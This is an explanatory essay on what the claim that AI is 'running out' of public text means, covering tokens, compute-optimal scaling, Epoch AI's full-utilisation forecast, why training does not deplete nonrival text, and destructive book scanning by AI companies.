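# What "running out" of public text means for a single training run

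## Training runs, text and the claim that text is running out

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by training it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, and each generation of models has been trained on far more than the last. For several years, researchers, company heads and journalists have warned that this growth cannot continue, because the supply of public text is finite and the largest datasets are catching up with it. The best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) at the research organisation Epoch AI, expects the largest datasets to match that supply between 2026 and 2032. Headlines usually shorten the claim to "AI is running out of data". That phrase can mean several different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what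 happens to text in training.

### What a run does with text

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a whole short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, so the text becomes a list of integers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, converted 20.3 million web documents containing 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. Villalobos and colleagues put the figure at around 0.8 for large samples of English.

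The number of tokens in a text depends somewhat on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that a model with strong Korean abilities was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. The model's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, and the paper calculates that the same text would have come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in its comparison.

A training run is one continuous process that uses a dataset and computation to produce one set of model weights. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine the model's predictions, and a large model has many billions of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text.

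In a training run, the training program takes a batch of passages from the dataset. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program looks up the probability given to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.3 for 0.1. The average penalty is the loss, and lower is better. The program then works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the loss on this batch, makes those changes and fetches the next batch. To see whether the model has learned something general, developers measure the loss on text they kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this.

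The training loop reads the text but changes only the weights, so the text file is the same, byte for byte, when the run ends. Developers plan on this. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on models that send each token through only some of their parts, joins its documents end to end, cuts them into pieces of 1,024 tokens and saves the result as a single file "for efficient reuse across runs".

A training run can process the same text more than once, so there are two ways to count its tokens. Unique tokens are the tokens in the dataset, each counted once. Tokens seen are all the tokens the run processes, including repeats. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset. The standard run of Kaplan and colleagues made 250,000 updates to the weights, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 131 billion tokens seen. Their dataset, excluding the held-out part, had about 22 billion unique tokens,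 so the run went through it nearly six times.

Published figures mix the two counts too often. Villalobos and colleagues define dataset size as the number of tokens in the dataset and warn in a footnote against confusing it with the number of tokens seen in training. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a chart built on Epoch AI's records, also counts unique data points. A developer who announces a model "trained on 15 trillion tokens" may mean either count.

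### Why larger runs need more text

The computation in a run depends, to a good approximation, on two quantities: the number of parameters N and the number of tokens seen D. Kaplan and colleagues explain why. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by something and adds the result to a running total, so each token costs about 2N arithmetic operations. Working backwards to find how each weight should change costs about twice as much again, another 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and over the whole run

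C = 6ND,

where C is the training computation in FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. (In models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, N here means the parameters in use.) A repeated token costs as much as a new one, because the formula counts tokens seen.

A developer with a fixed budget C therefore faces a choice. It can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on a lot of text, for the same money. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best split. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the final loss with the formula

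L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can guess every next word. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.

The need for more text follows from this formula. If a developer holds D fixed and keeps enlarging the model, the second term shrinks towards zero but the third does not change, so the loss can never drop below E + B/D^β. Kaplan and colleagues had already found in 2020 that returns diminish if either the model or the dataset stays the same size while the other grows.

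The two groups disagreed on how fast the amount of training text should grow with computation. The 2020 paper recommended putting most of any extra computation into a bigger model. Its exponent implies only about 3.5 times as many tokens for a hundred times the computation. Developers largely followed this advice, and several of the biggest models of the next two years trained on roughly 300 billion tokens whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which means ten times the tokens for a hundred times the computation. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier group's use of one training schedule, of about 130 billion tokens, for all its models. Partway through such a schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to stop there. The earlier group therefore underestimated how well models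 do when trained on less than 130 billion tokens, which contributed to its conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text.

From the 2022 result came a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. A run whose model size and dataset size give the lowest loss for its computation is compute-optimal, and the rule says roughly where that point lies. The standard example is Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their prediction. It has 70 billion parameters, and 20 times 70 billion is 1.4 trillion tokens, or somewhat over a trillion English words. The computation is

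C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training Chinchilla took about as much computation as training an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Both drew on the same collection of text, MassiveText, in slightly different proportions. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but scored 67.6% on a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, chiefly because it trained on more text.

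If tokens must rise with parameters, the numbers soon become large. Hoffmann and colleagues projected these compute-optimal runs:

| Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 205 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.5 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 21 trillion |
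| 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 216 trillion |

The lower rows deserve some caution because they extrapolate far beyond the models in the experiments. The general pattern, that tokens and parameters should grow at roughly the same rate, has held up better than the exact figure of 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 fit, notes that other groups have also found this pattern, though one found that the best ratio is lower when the text is better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the figure of 20 as a calibration from real runs, since it does not follow cleanly from the fitted constants. The rule also does not cover how much a second reading of the same text is worth, which matters a good deal for any argument about scarcity. All the runs in the 2022 analysis used less than one epoch of data, so every token they saw was new.

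Developers now routinely depart from this rule by overtraining, which means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on more than ten times the number of tokens recommended in 2022, and the smaller OLMo-7B on 17.5 times. Some developers overtrained less. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists Qwen2-72B at about 96 tokens per parameter and Nemotron-4 340B at about 26. Developers usually overtrain to make a model cheaper to use, as Tramel (2026) explains in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*. They train a model once and may then serve it billions of times, so the savings from running a smaller model can exceed the cost of the extra training. Growing training budgets already increase the demand for text, and overtraining increases it further. Pablo Villalobos of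 Epoch AI estimated for Nature in December 2024 that the number of tokens used to train language models had risen a hundredfold since 2020, from hundreds of billions to tens of trillions.

### The statements that spread the claim

On 13 December 2024, the day after that article appeared, Ilya Sutskever gave a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference in Vancouver. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had been its chief scientist. The Reuters report *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024) gives his central argument that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power is growing, data is not, and "we have but one internet". The most widely repeated phrase from the talk was "peak data". Sutskever also compared data to fossil fuel, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will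 be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

By the arithmetic above, if C keeps rising and the supply of new text does not, a developer can no longer follow the 2022 rule of raising N and new text together. This gives Sutskever's remark a fairly definite meaning, and it fits the words "as we know it". He went on to suggest ways forward, including model-generated data and models that compare several answers before choosing one.

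A few weeks later, on 8 January 2025, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, made a much larger claim than Sutskever's. In an interview with the marketing executive Mark Penn streamed on X, Musk said that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that this "happened basically last year". Rogelberg (2025) reported the remark in Fortune, in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*. In a longer quotation in Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says all human data for AI training exhausted in 2024* (2025), Musk included "the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos". His claim is also larger than the Epoch AI forecast, which concerns public text and puts the limit later. Taken literally, it is hard to believe, because private messages and company records are human data too, and most of them have never been used for training.

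News reports soon combined the two statements, and so did critics. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes both and answers that AI has so far touched less than 0.01% of the world's data, and that companies, governments and individuals hold the rest. OpenMined has an interest in this argument, since it is a non-profit that builds networks for access to private data. Its estimate is a fair reply to Musk's "all human data", but it doesn't settle whether public text is scarce. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, also co-wrote the paper for which Sutskever was receiving an award on the day of his statement. In November 2025, Vinyals wrote "No walls in sight!" about the jump between two versions of Gemini.

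The claim was still appearing in August 2026, when the Chinese business site Huxiu ran an article titled *AI 正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), roughly "AI is eating up the internet, and we have almost nothing left to feed it".

### Three readings of "running out"

Much of this language suggests that training consumes text. In Fortune's headline, models have "gobbled up" the data, and in the Nature feature, researchers have sucked the internet nearly dry. PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025) says that if Musk and Sutskever are right, all the available data on the internet "has already been used up". This wording suggests that text used in one training run is no longer available, or no longer useful, for the next.

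On a second reading, the AI industry as a whole is drawing down one common supply. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* describes a supply that is "running low" and a depletion that forces companies to look elsewhere. The date of exhaustion would then depend on how much all developers take together, and every new developer would bring it closer for the others. Huxiu's article uses the image of an overgrazed pasture, but its main point is that people stop writing in public once they can ask a chatbot. It reports that monthly questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow fell from over 200,000 to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. That would mean a loss of future text, which is a separate question from whether training depletes the text already written.

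The third reading is that progress stops when the limit arrives. A BBC podcast cited by OpenMined asked whether AI had hit a "data brick wall", and Nature wrote of a "data crash" in 2028. Rogelberg's article is milder, describing the shortage as slowing development. It quotes Tamay Besiroglu, one of the Epoch AI forecasters, who told the Associated Press that if you are short of data, you "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore". Headlines about a wall tend to turn this prediction of lost efficiency into a prediction that progress will halt.

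## What the forecast compares: one run's dataset and the stock of text

The Epoch AI forecast is narrower than any of these readings. Villalobos and colleagues first published it in 2022 and revised it in June 2024, and the dates now in circulation come from the revision. It compares the size of the datasets behind the largest training runs with the amount of public human-written text that is good enough to train on. Datasets have grown much faster than the supply of text, so if both trends continue, the largest dataset will eventually be as large as the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the full stock will be used "in a training run", in the singular, between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

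The paper uses both "full utilisation" and "exhaustion" for the point at which one training run's dataset is as large as the effective stock of text. "Full utilisation" is the better name. The effective stock is all public human-written text, minus text too poor in quality to use, plus an allowance for training on the rest more than once.

### The two curves

Villalobos and colleagues project dataset sizes in two ways and give each half the weight. For one projection, they fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and found that datasets had grown about 2.4 times a year. The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, so the trend is

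D(y) = 10 trillion × 2.4^(y − 2024).

That gives 24 trillion tokens in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028.

The other projection begins with the computation that the largest run of each year is likely to use, and applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If N = D/20, then C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20, and solving for D gives

D(y) = √(20 × C(y) / 6).

This projection stays close to the historical trend until about 2030, then falls below it because chips, electricity and money limit how fast computation can grow.

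The stock has its own equation:

S(y) = web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte × (1 + g)^(y − 2024),

where g is the yearly growth of text on the web.

None of these equations subtracts the text that earlier runs trained on, so in the paper's model the 2028 run can use the full stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Past datasets are used only to estimate the growth rate of 2.4. If training used text up, next year's stock would be this year's stock plus new writing, minus the text used in training. On the trend above, the largest runs of 2024 to 2027 would then remove a total of 230 trillion tokens, leaving 70 trillion for the 2028 run, plus whatever people had written in the meantime.

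In this model, text leaves the stock only when web pages disappear. Estimates of the share of links that break each year range from 2% to 16%. Google's index seems not to have grown in a decade even though people keep adding pages, possibly because losses roughly cancel the additions. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a growth rate between 0 and 10% a year for the stock. The choice makes little difference to the forecast date. Ten years of growth at 20% instead of 10% would make the stock about 2.4 times as large, and datasets grow by that much in a single year.

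### From 510 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web text, looked up how many results Google reports for each, and scaled up. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. That was their median estimate, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is rough because they took the counts from Google's programming interface, and the ordinary search page shows only about half as many results for the same words.

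An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives 250 billion × 7,000 / 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. When Villalobos and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in all the factors together, the median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

This median lies between two other estimates. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training datasets come, holds about 130 trillion tokens. For an upper bound, the paper estimates how much text internet users produce each year (180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024) and adds up the years, which gives 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the many pages that search engines cannot reach.

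Much of the indexed web is useless for training. There is no agreed measure of quality, so the paper counts one dataset as better than another of similar size if it produces a better model. In one experiment it cites, Marion and colleagues (2023) used ordinary filters to cut a sample of Common Crawl to 20% of its size. They got the best model by then discarding half of the remainder, which left 10% of the original. From this and similar results, Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

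The last step is the allowance for repetition. A run gets some benefit from reading good text again, and the paper credits this with multiplying the useful supply by up to 5. If 20% of the text survives filtering and repetition triples its worth, the effective stock is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens.

That is the headline figure in Villalobos and colleagues' summary for Epoch AI's website, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In the paper, the two curves cross a little higher, at about 400 trillion. Multiplying by 4 instead of 3 would be enough to produce the difference.

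The stock of text is much smaller without the allowance for repetition. The table gives the number of usable unique tokens, in trillions, for the low, median and high estimates of the indexed web.

| Size of the indexed web | 10% kept | 20% kept | 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 trillion | 13 | 26 | 52 |
| 510 trillion | 51 | 102 | 204 |
| 2,100 trillion | 210 | 420 | 840 |

The median estimate of the effective stock, 300 trillion tokens, then represents between 50 and 200 trillion unique tokens. It can be thought of as roughly 100 trillion unique tokens, each counted three times.

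### Repeats on one side only

The paper's dataset sizes leave out repeats but its effective stock includes them, so the two are not in the same units. Taken literally, full utilisation would need a run with 300 trillion unique tokens, and on the central estimate only about a third of that exists.

The comparison makes sense if both curves are in tokens seen. The crossing is then the year in which the largest run needs about 300 trillion training tokens, the most it can get from about three passes over all the usable text. The projection from computation already counts tokens seen, since the formula C = 6ND includes every token a run processes. The historical projection uses recorded dataset sizes, which equal tokens seen only when a run makes one pass over its data. According to Villalobos and colleagues, runs typically make between one and four passes, so the historical curve could be too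 low by as much as a factor of four. With growth of 2.4 times a year, that error would move the crossing by about a year and a half.

The distinction matters more to a developer who wants every token to be new. On the same trend, the largest run needs 100 trillion tokens about 15 months before it needs 300 trillion, so this developer would reach the limit more than a year before the forecast's date, even though the amount of text is the same.

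### How the estimate has moved

The 2022 version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would be fully used by 2024. It estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, based on a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Villalobos and colleagues explain that two later findings moved the date to 2028. Carefully filtered web text trains models at least as well as curated text, which made the estimated supply about five times larger, and repeating text during training increased it by another factor of 2 to 5.

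In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the first estimate, made in 2022, of the whole supply of high-quality text. Meta's run was possible because much of the text excluded from that estimate was usable. The forecast date therefore depends considerably on which text the forecasters count as usable, and they have already had to revise that definition once.

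A second Epoch AI estimate, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024), reached a similar date with a simpler calculation. It compared the 15 trillion tokens of the largest known dataset with an indexed web of about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as much. A compute-optimal run with 30 times the text also has 30 times the parameters, so it needs 900 times the computation. Computation growing fourfold each year reaches that level in about five years. The calculation included the whole indexed web, without filtering for quality or allowing for repetition. These two omissions partly offset each other, because keeping a fifth of the text and counting it three times gives 60% of the original amount.

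The same report estimated that images and video could raise the total to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion effective tokens. People who quote this estimate sometimes fail to distinguish it from the stock of text.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, expected that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data in general would not. It put the recent growth of datasets at 2.7 times a year. Another Epoch AI page, which lists dataset sizes by model, gives 3.7 times a year for language models. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, datasets reach 300 trillion in a little under four years at the paper's rate of 2.4, but in about two years and seven months at 3.7. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and *Data Insights*, two pages that list its research up to November 2026, show no newer estimate of the stock of text or of when it might run out.

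### Where a 2026 run stands

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, is one of the developers that still disclose how much text they train on. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a pretraining dataset of more than 32 trillion tokens. The smaller of the two V4 models trained on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion, so each run went through the dataset roughly once.

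Thirty-three trillion tokens is 11% of the effective stock of 300 trillion. If the dataset contains few repeats, though, it is fairer to compare it with the stock of unique text. Thirty-two trillion tokens is about a third of the central estimate of 100 trillion, and between 16% and 64% of the range from 50 to 200 trillion. If the indexed web is as small as the low estimate, with only 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens, a dataset of this size could be as large as all the usable text on it. The stock is too uncertain to say with confidence whether the best-documented runs have used a tenth of the available text or most of it.

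All these percentages probably overstate how much public human-written text DeepSeek used. The report lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers. Some of the code and mathematics may lie outside the web text that Villalobos and colleagues counted. DeepSeek (2026) also says in the model's documentation that it trains on data licensed from other companies as well as public text. Its engineers filtered mass-produced automatic text out of the web pages, but the dataset may still contain synthetic text that they deliberately made or chose, and it may repeat favoured sources. A run on 33 trillion tokens therefore used at most 33 trillion unique tokens of public human writing, and may well have used considerably fewer.

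The disclosed figures do not follow the projected curve very closely. In Epoch AI's list, the largest dataset of April 2024 is Llama 3's, with 15 trillion tokens. A year later, Alibaba's Qwen3 has 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many. DeepSeek-V4 came a year after Qwen3 and used slightly fewer tokens, although the trend projected 58 trillion by then. One company's choice is weak evidence of a slowdown, but it does suggest that a model can be strong with a smaller dataset than the trend projects, since *DeepSeek-V4* places its larger model only about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

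Epoch AI's list has one apparent exception, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights from August 2025. The list gives its dataset as 150 trillion tokens, which would be half the effective stock, but this looks like an estimate of tokens seen in training, counting repeats, worked out from the computation. Dividing the listed training computation, 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by six times the number of tokens gives about 5 billion parameters, close to the number the model uses for each token. Our World in Data describes Epoch AI's measure as a count of unique data points, but in this case the run may have read a much smaller dataset several times.

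OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading closed laboratories, don't publish dataset sizes for their strongest models, so outsiders must estimate them from the computation used in training. Villalobos and colleagues estimated about 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, assuming both runs were compute-optimal. Epoch AI later listed GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion. Because estimates for a 2023 model differ by more than a factor of two, any figure for how close the largest runs of 2026 come to the stock of public text is at best a guess.

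### What "running out" can mean

The forecasters are partly to blame for the confusion about their result. Their paper uses the term "exhaustion year". When the revised version appeared, one of them, Tamay Besiroglu, compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" in an Associated Press story, which MoneySense carried as *Will the AI “gold rush” last?* The story adds that gold rushes deplete finite natural resources. A miner who takes gold from a river leaves less for the next miner, but nothing in the paper's equations represents this kind of depletion. PBS's version, *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*, also says that researchers "overtrain" on the same sources several times. That confuses repetition with overtraining, since a developer can overtrain a model without repeating any text.

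At least five different claims go by the name of running out, and they can come true at different times.

People sometimes use "running out" to mean that every page has been used to train at least one model. This could happen long before full utilisation. If ten developers divided the usable web into ten equal parts and trained one model on each, every page would have been used, but each developer could still train on ten times as much text. The forecast cannot predict when this will happen because it tracks only the size of the largest datasets, not how much different datasets overlap.

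The forecast estimates the date of full utilisation, when one run's dataset will be as large as the effective stock. This compares only their sizes. A developer could reach 300 trillion tokens by adding code, licensed archives and synthetic text while leaving out a large part of the public web. The curves would then cross even though no model had been trained on all the usable public text.

If the trend continued for one year after the crossing, the next run would need about 720 trillion tokens from a stock of little more than 300 trillion. The forecast therefore supports the claim that the largest runs will need more text than exists, as long as developers keep to the trend. Whether a developer runs short depends on how much text it plans to use. A developer content to train on 33 trillion tokens would not face this shortage, while one that overtrained heavily would face it sooner.

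At full utilisation, all of the usable text is still there, and the next model can train on it too. The forecast therefore does not support the much stronger claim that nothing useful is left. People also keep writing. If the web grows by 5% a year, a usable stock of 100 trillion unique tokens gains about 5 trillion annually. Developers may also find other sources, such as synthetic text, or methods that get more out of each token. Villalobos and colleagues write that full use of public text "does not necessarily imply that training data will bottleneck ML scaling at that time".

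Finally, text can become unavailable when someone restricts access to it. A website can block the programs that collect pages, a forum can move behind a login, and a court can rule that training on a book needs the publisher's permission. The text still exists, but some developers can no longer use it. The forecast doesn't account for this, since it counts pages in Google's index whether or not their owners allow training. Epoch AI thinks copyright is unlikely to reduce the total volume much but could deprive developers of some of the best text, such as books and reputable news. OpenAI has signed licences with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media, so a page that is closed to one company may be open to another.

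Changes in access would have to be very large to move the date far. If half of the usable text became inaccessible, the crossing would come only about nine or ten months earlier, because datasets more than double every year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding all the text on closed social platforms and in messaging apps would delay the crossing by about a year and a half. They doubt that any developer could do this, since it would violate users' privacy on an enormous scale and the text belongs to rival companies.

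## Why training does not use text up

The forecast's equations don't subtract text that earlier runs trained on from the stock. This is correct because one party can use a text without leaving less of it for anyone else. Economists call such a good nonrival. A kilogram of rice is rival because whoever eats it leaves less for other people. A hammer is also rival, even though it lasts for years, because two carpenters can't swing it at the same time.

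Excludability is a separate property. A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. Will Rinehart, in an essay for the CGO, a research centre at Utah State University, credits Vincent and Elinor Ostrom with making rivalry a dimension of its own. Earlier economists had sorted goods mainly by whether a seller could shut people out, which put television broadcasts in the same class as fisheries. The Ostroms separated them because a viewer takes nothing from other viewers, while a boat that lands fish leaves fewer in the sea. The two properties combine in four ways:

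| | Easy to keep others out | Hard to keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| One use leaves less for others | a barrel of oil, a printed book | fish in the open sea |
| One use leaves as much for others | a news archive behind a login | a web page open to everyone |

A developer can have three different complaints about text. Depletion means that less text remains. Exclusion means that the text remains but the developer is not allowed to have it. Loss of advantage means that the developer and its competitors all have the text, so it gives none of them a lead.

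A company that loses an advantage in this way loses something of commercial value, but the loss does not make its models worse. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues does not depend on what other companies have trained on.

### An input that firms can share

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020), the best-known economic treatment, starts from the observation that data is "infinitely usable". Any number of firms can use the same million labelled images or the same census at the same time. The paper treats data as a factor of production, an input like labour or machinery, and distinguishes it from ideas, which are instructions for making something. In its example of a self-driving car, the sensor recordings are data, and the driving software is an idea that engineers produce using the data. By the same distinction, web text is data, and a program that can write is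 much closer to an idea.

Machinery doesn't work like this. Each factory must have its own, and if it were nonrival, every car worker in the economy could use the whole industry's equipment at once. The working-paper version, Jones and Tonetti (2019), includes a simple model that shows what the difference is worth. A firm's output is

Y = D^η × L,

where L is its labour, D is the data it can use, and η (eta) measures how much data matters. Take ten identical firms and, purely for illustration, set η to 0.1. If data were rival, the firms would have to divide it, and each would have a tenth. Its output would then be 0.1^0.1, or about 79%, of what it could produce with all the data. Since data is nonrival, each firm can have all of it, and the loss of 21% need not happen. Labour offers no such escape, because an engineer who works for one firm this afternoon isn't working for the other nine.

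Firms may still refuse to share data. Jones and Tonetti expect a firm to hoard data when selling it would help a competitor displace the firm. *Is there a way that companies can use consumer data* (2020), a summary on the American Economic Association's website, reports that firms in the model sell their competitors only 25% of the data that consumers would choose to sell if consumers owned it. That figure comes from a simulation about personal data, such as medical records and location histories, so it does not carry over to web text. But web text can also be intact and still unavailable to a firm because someone else is withholding it.

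### From a web page to a set of weights

Training does not use text up because a training run works on a copy. Making the copy leaves the source unchanged, and training on it changes the model's weights without affecting the source. The same text is therefore still there for the next run.

In the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge William Alsup gives an unusually detailed public account of how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, copied books for training. The company kept a central library of digital files. Its engineers chose books from the library and made working copies. They removed headers, footers and page numbers to produce cleaned copies, then converted those into tokens. The training process copied the tokenised versions repeatedly. Anthropic conceded that it would be impractical even to estimate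 how many copies it had made of each book.

Training did not remove files from Anthropic's library. The company planned to "store everything forever", and it kept books even after deciding never to train on them again. It also made two different selections from the same scanned books, one for each of two models. The writers who sued argued that a finished model contains compressed copies of the books it was trained on, and Alsup assumed this in his ruling. If they are right, training adds a copy of each book.

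Ten laboratories can train on the same web page because the server sends each of them a copy and keeps its own. Another laboratory can fetch the page next year, if the owner has left it up, and learn as much from it as the first ten did. By contrast, ten refineries that want the same barrel of oil must divide it or let one of them take it all, and the oil is gone once somebody burns the fuel.

This shows only that the text still exists. A developer also needs access to the text, and the text must be worth training on. Most of the difficult cases involve one of these two requirements.

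### Gold, oil and the tops of mountains

*The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’* (O'Brien, 2024), the Associated Press report that included Besiroglu's gold-rush comparison, also described the AI field as draining its reserves of human writing. In the same report, Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, continued the metaphor: "Maybe you don't lop off the tops of every mountain". She also found it odd that people were having "natural resource conversations" about things that humans had written.

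The comparison is accurate in several ways. The stock of text is finite and grows much more slowly than the largest datasets. Miners work the easiest deposits first, and developers likewise began with pages that anyone could download and only later turned to paid archives and printed books. AI companies have also been racing to sign agreements with forums and publishers, much as miners in a gold rush race to stake claims.

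Copying a web page for training leaves the original intact, unlike burning oil, which destroys it, or mining gold, which removes it from the ground. Any number of developers can copy the same page without degrading it, though text that they all have gives none of them an advantage over the others.

Economists had objected to the oil comparison before language models made it popular again. The American Economic Association said, "Data is not an oil field." Jones and Tonetti cite Hal Varian's observation that because data is nonrival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, access to it may matter more than ownership.

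Comparing web text to oil affects what people think they should do about it. A country that leaves oil in the ground has more of it later, but rationing web text would save nothing, because training on a page does not remove any of its words.

### Books that scanners destroy

Developers do consume something in the case of printed books. Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, reproduces part of a Washington Post report on Anthropic's Project Panama, which an internal document described as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world". Within about a year, the company had spent tens of millions of dollars buying and scanning millions of books. Its contractors cut off the spines, scanned the loose pages and threw the paper away.

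Amazon does much the same. For *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026), a bookseller hid a tracking device in a suspicious order of around 1,000 books, and the signal led to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. Amazon said only that it buys books through commercial channels to develop and improve its products. *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (Maiberg, 2026), a follow-up interview with a worker there, describes the routine. As the worker understood it, staff scan the barcodes to weed out duplicates. Once the books are scanned, the loose pages of many books go into one big box, and nobody could put a book back together from it.

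Scanning a book this way destroys the original paper, which is rival, but not the text, which isn't. The scan produces a file that the company can train on as often as it likes. The destruction happens before any training begins, and it is a choice made for speed. Google's earlier book-scanning project used books borrowed from libraries.

The effect on everyone else depends on how many other copies exist. For a textbook with thousands of copies in libraries, the loss is trivial. If a company cut up the last copy to scan it, the text would survive only in that company's files. Other developers would be excluded more severely than usual, because they could not find the text elsewhere. If the company later lost or deleted the file, the text would be gone. It would then be depleted in the full sense, but the cutting and the loss of the file would have caused this, not the training runs in between.

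It is unclear whether AI companies have ever destroyed the only copy of a book. Landymore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models*, reported in July that companies were destroying antique books even when hardly any copies remained. In TechnoLlama's *Fahrenheit 451 or Rainbows End*, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz reviewed the reporting behind such claims and found no evidence that AI companies had destroyed unique books. Most of the outrage drew on a July story by a 404 Media reporter, who complained in the outlet's *Behind the Blog* that a viral post had misrepresented it.

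Evidence from the book trade mostly suggests that the books being bought for scanning are ordinary ones. A bookseller in Maiberg's investigation, quoted by FlowingData, said that the very large orders never included very rare books without an ISBN. Another, in Kiowa County Press' *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books*, had received anonymous orders for obscure titles but nothing of antique value. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*, examined one list of 3,001 titles and found mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. Anthropic told Sataua that it does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

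Guadamuz wrote before the Amazon investigation, which weakens the reassurance a little. Maiberg describes the book with the tracker as rare, and the warehouse worker remembered stapled papers once presented to the British Parliament. But a rare book may still have dozens of surviving copies, and none of these reports identifies a text whose last copy went through a scanner. The companies don't publish lists of what they scan, so outsiders can't rule out that this has happened.

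American law makes it more likely that scanned text stays private. Alsup held that Anthropic's scanning of purchased books was fair use, a use that needs no permission from the copyright owner. Part of his reasoning, in a passage that TechnoLlama quotes, was that the digital copy had replaced the paper one and that nobody had shown that Anthropic shared it outside the company. Guadamuz concludes that the ruling gives companies a reason to destroy the paper, though it does not oblige them to. It also gives them a reason to keep the scans to themselves, because a company that gave its files to rivals would weaken its own defence.

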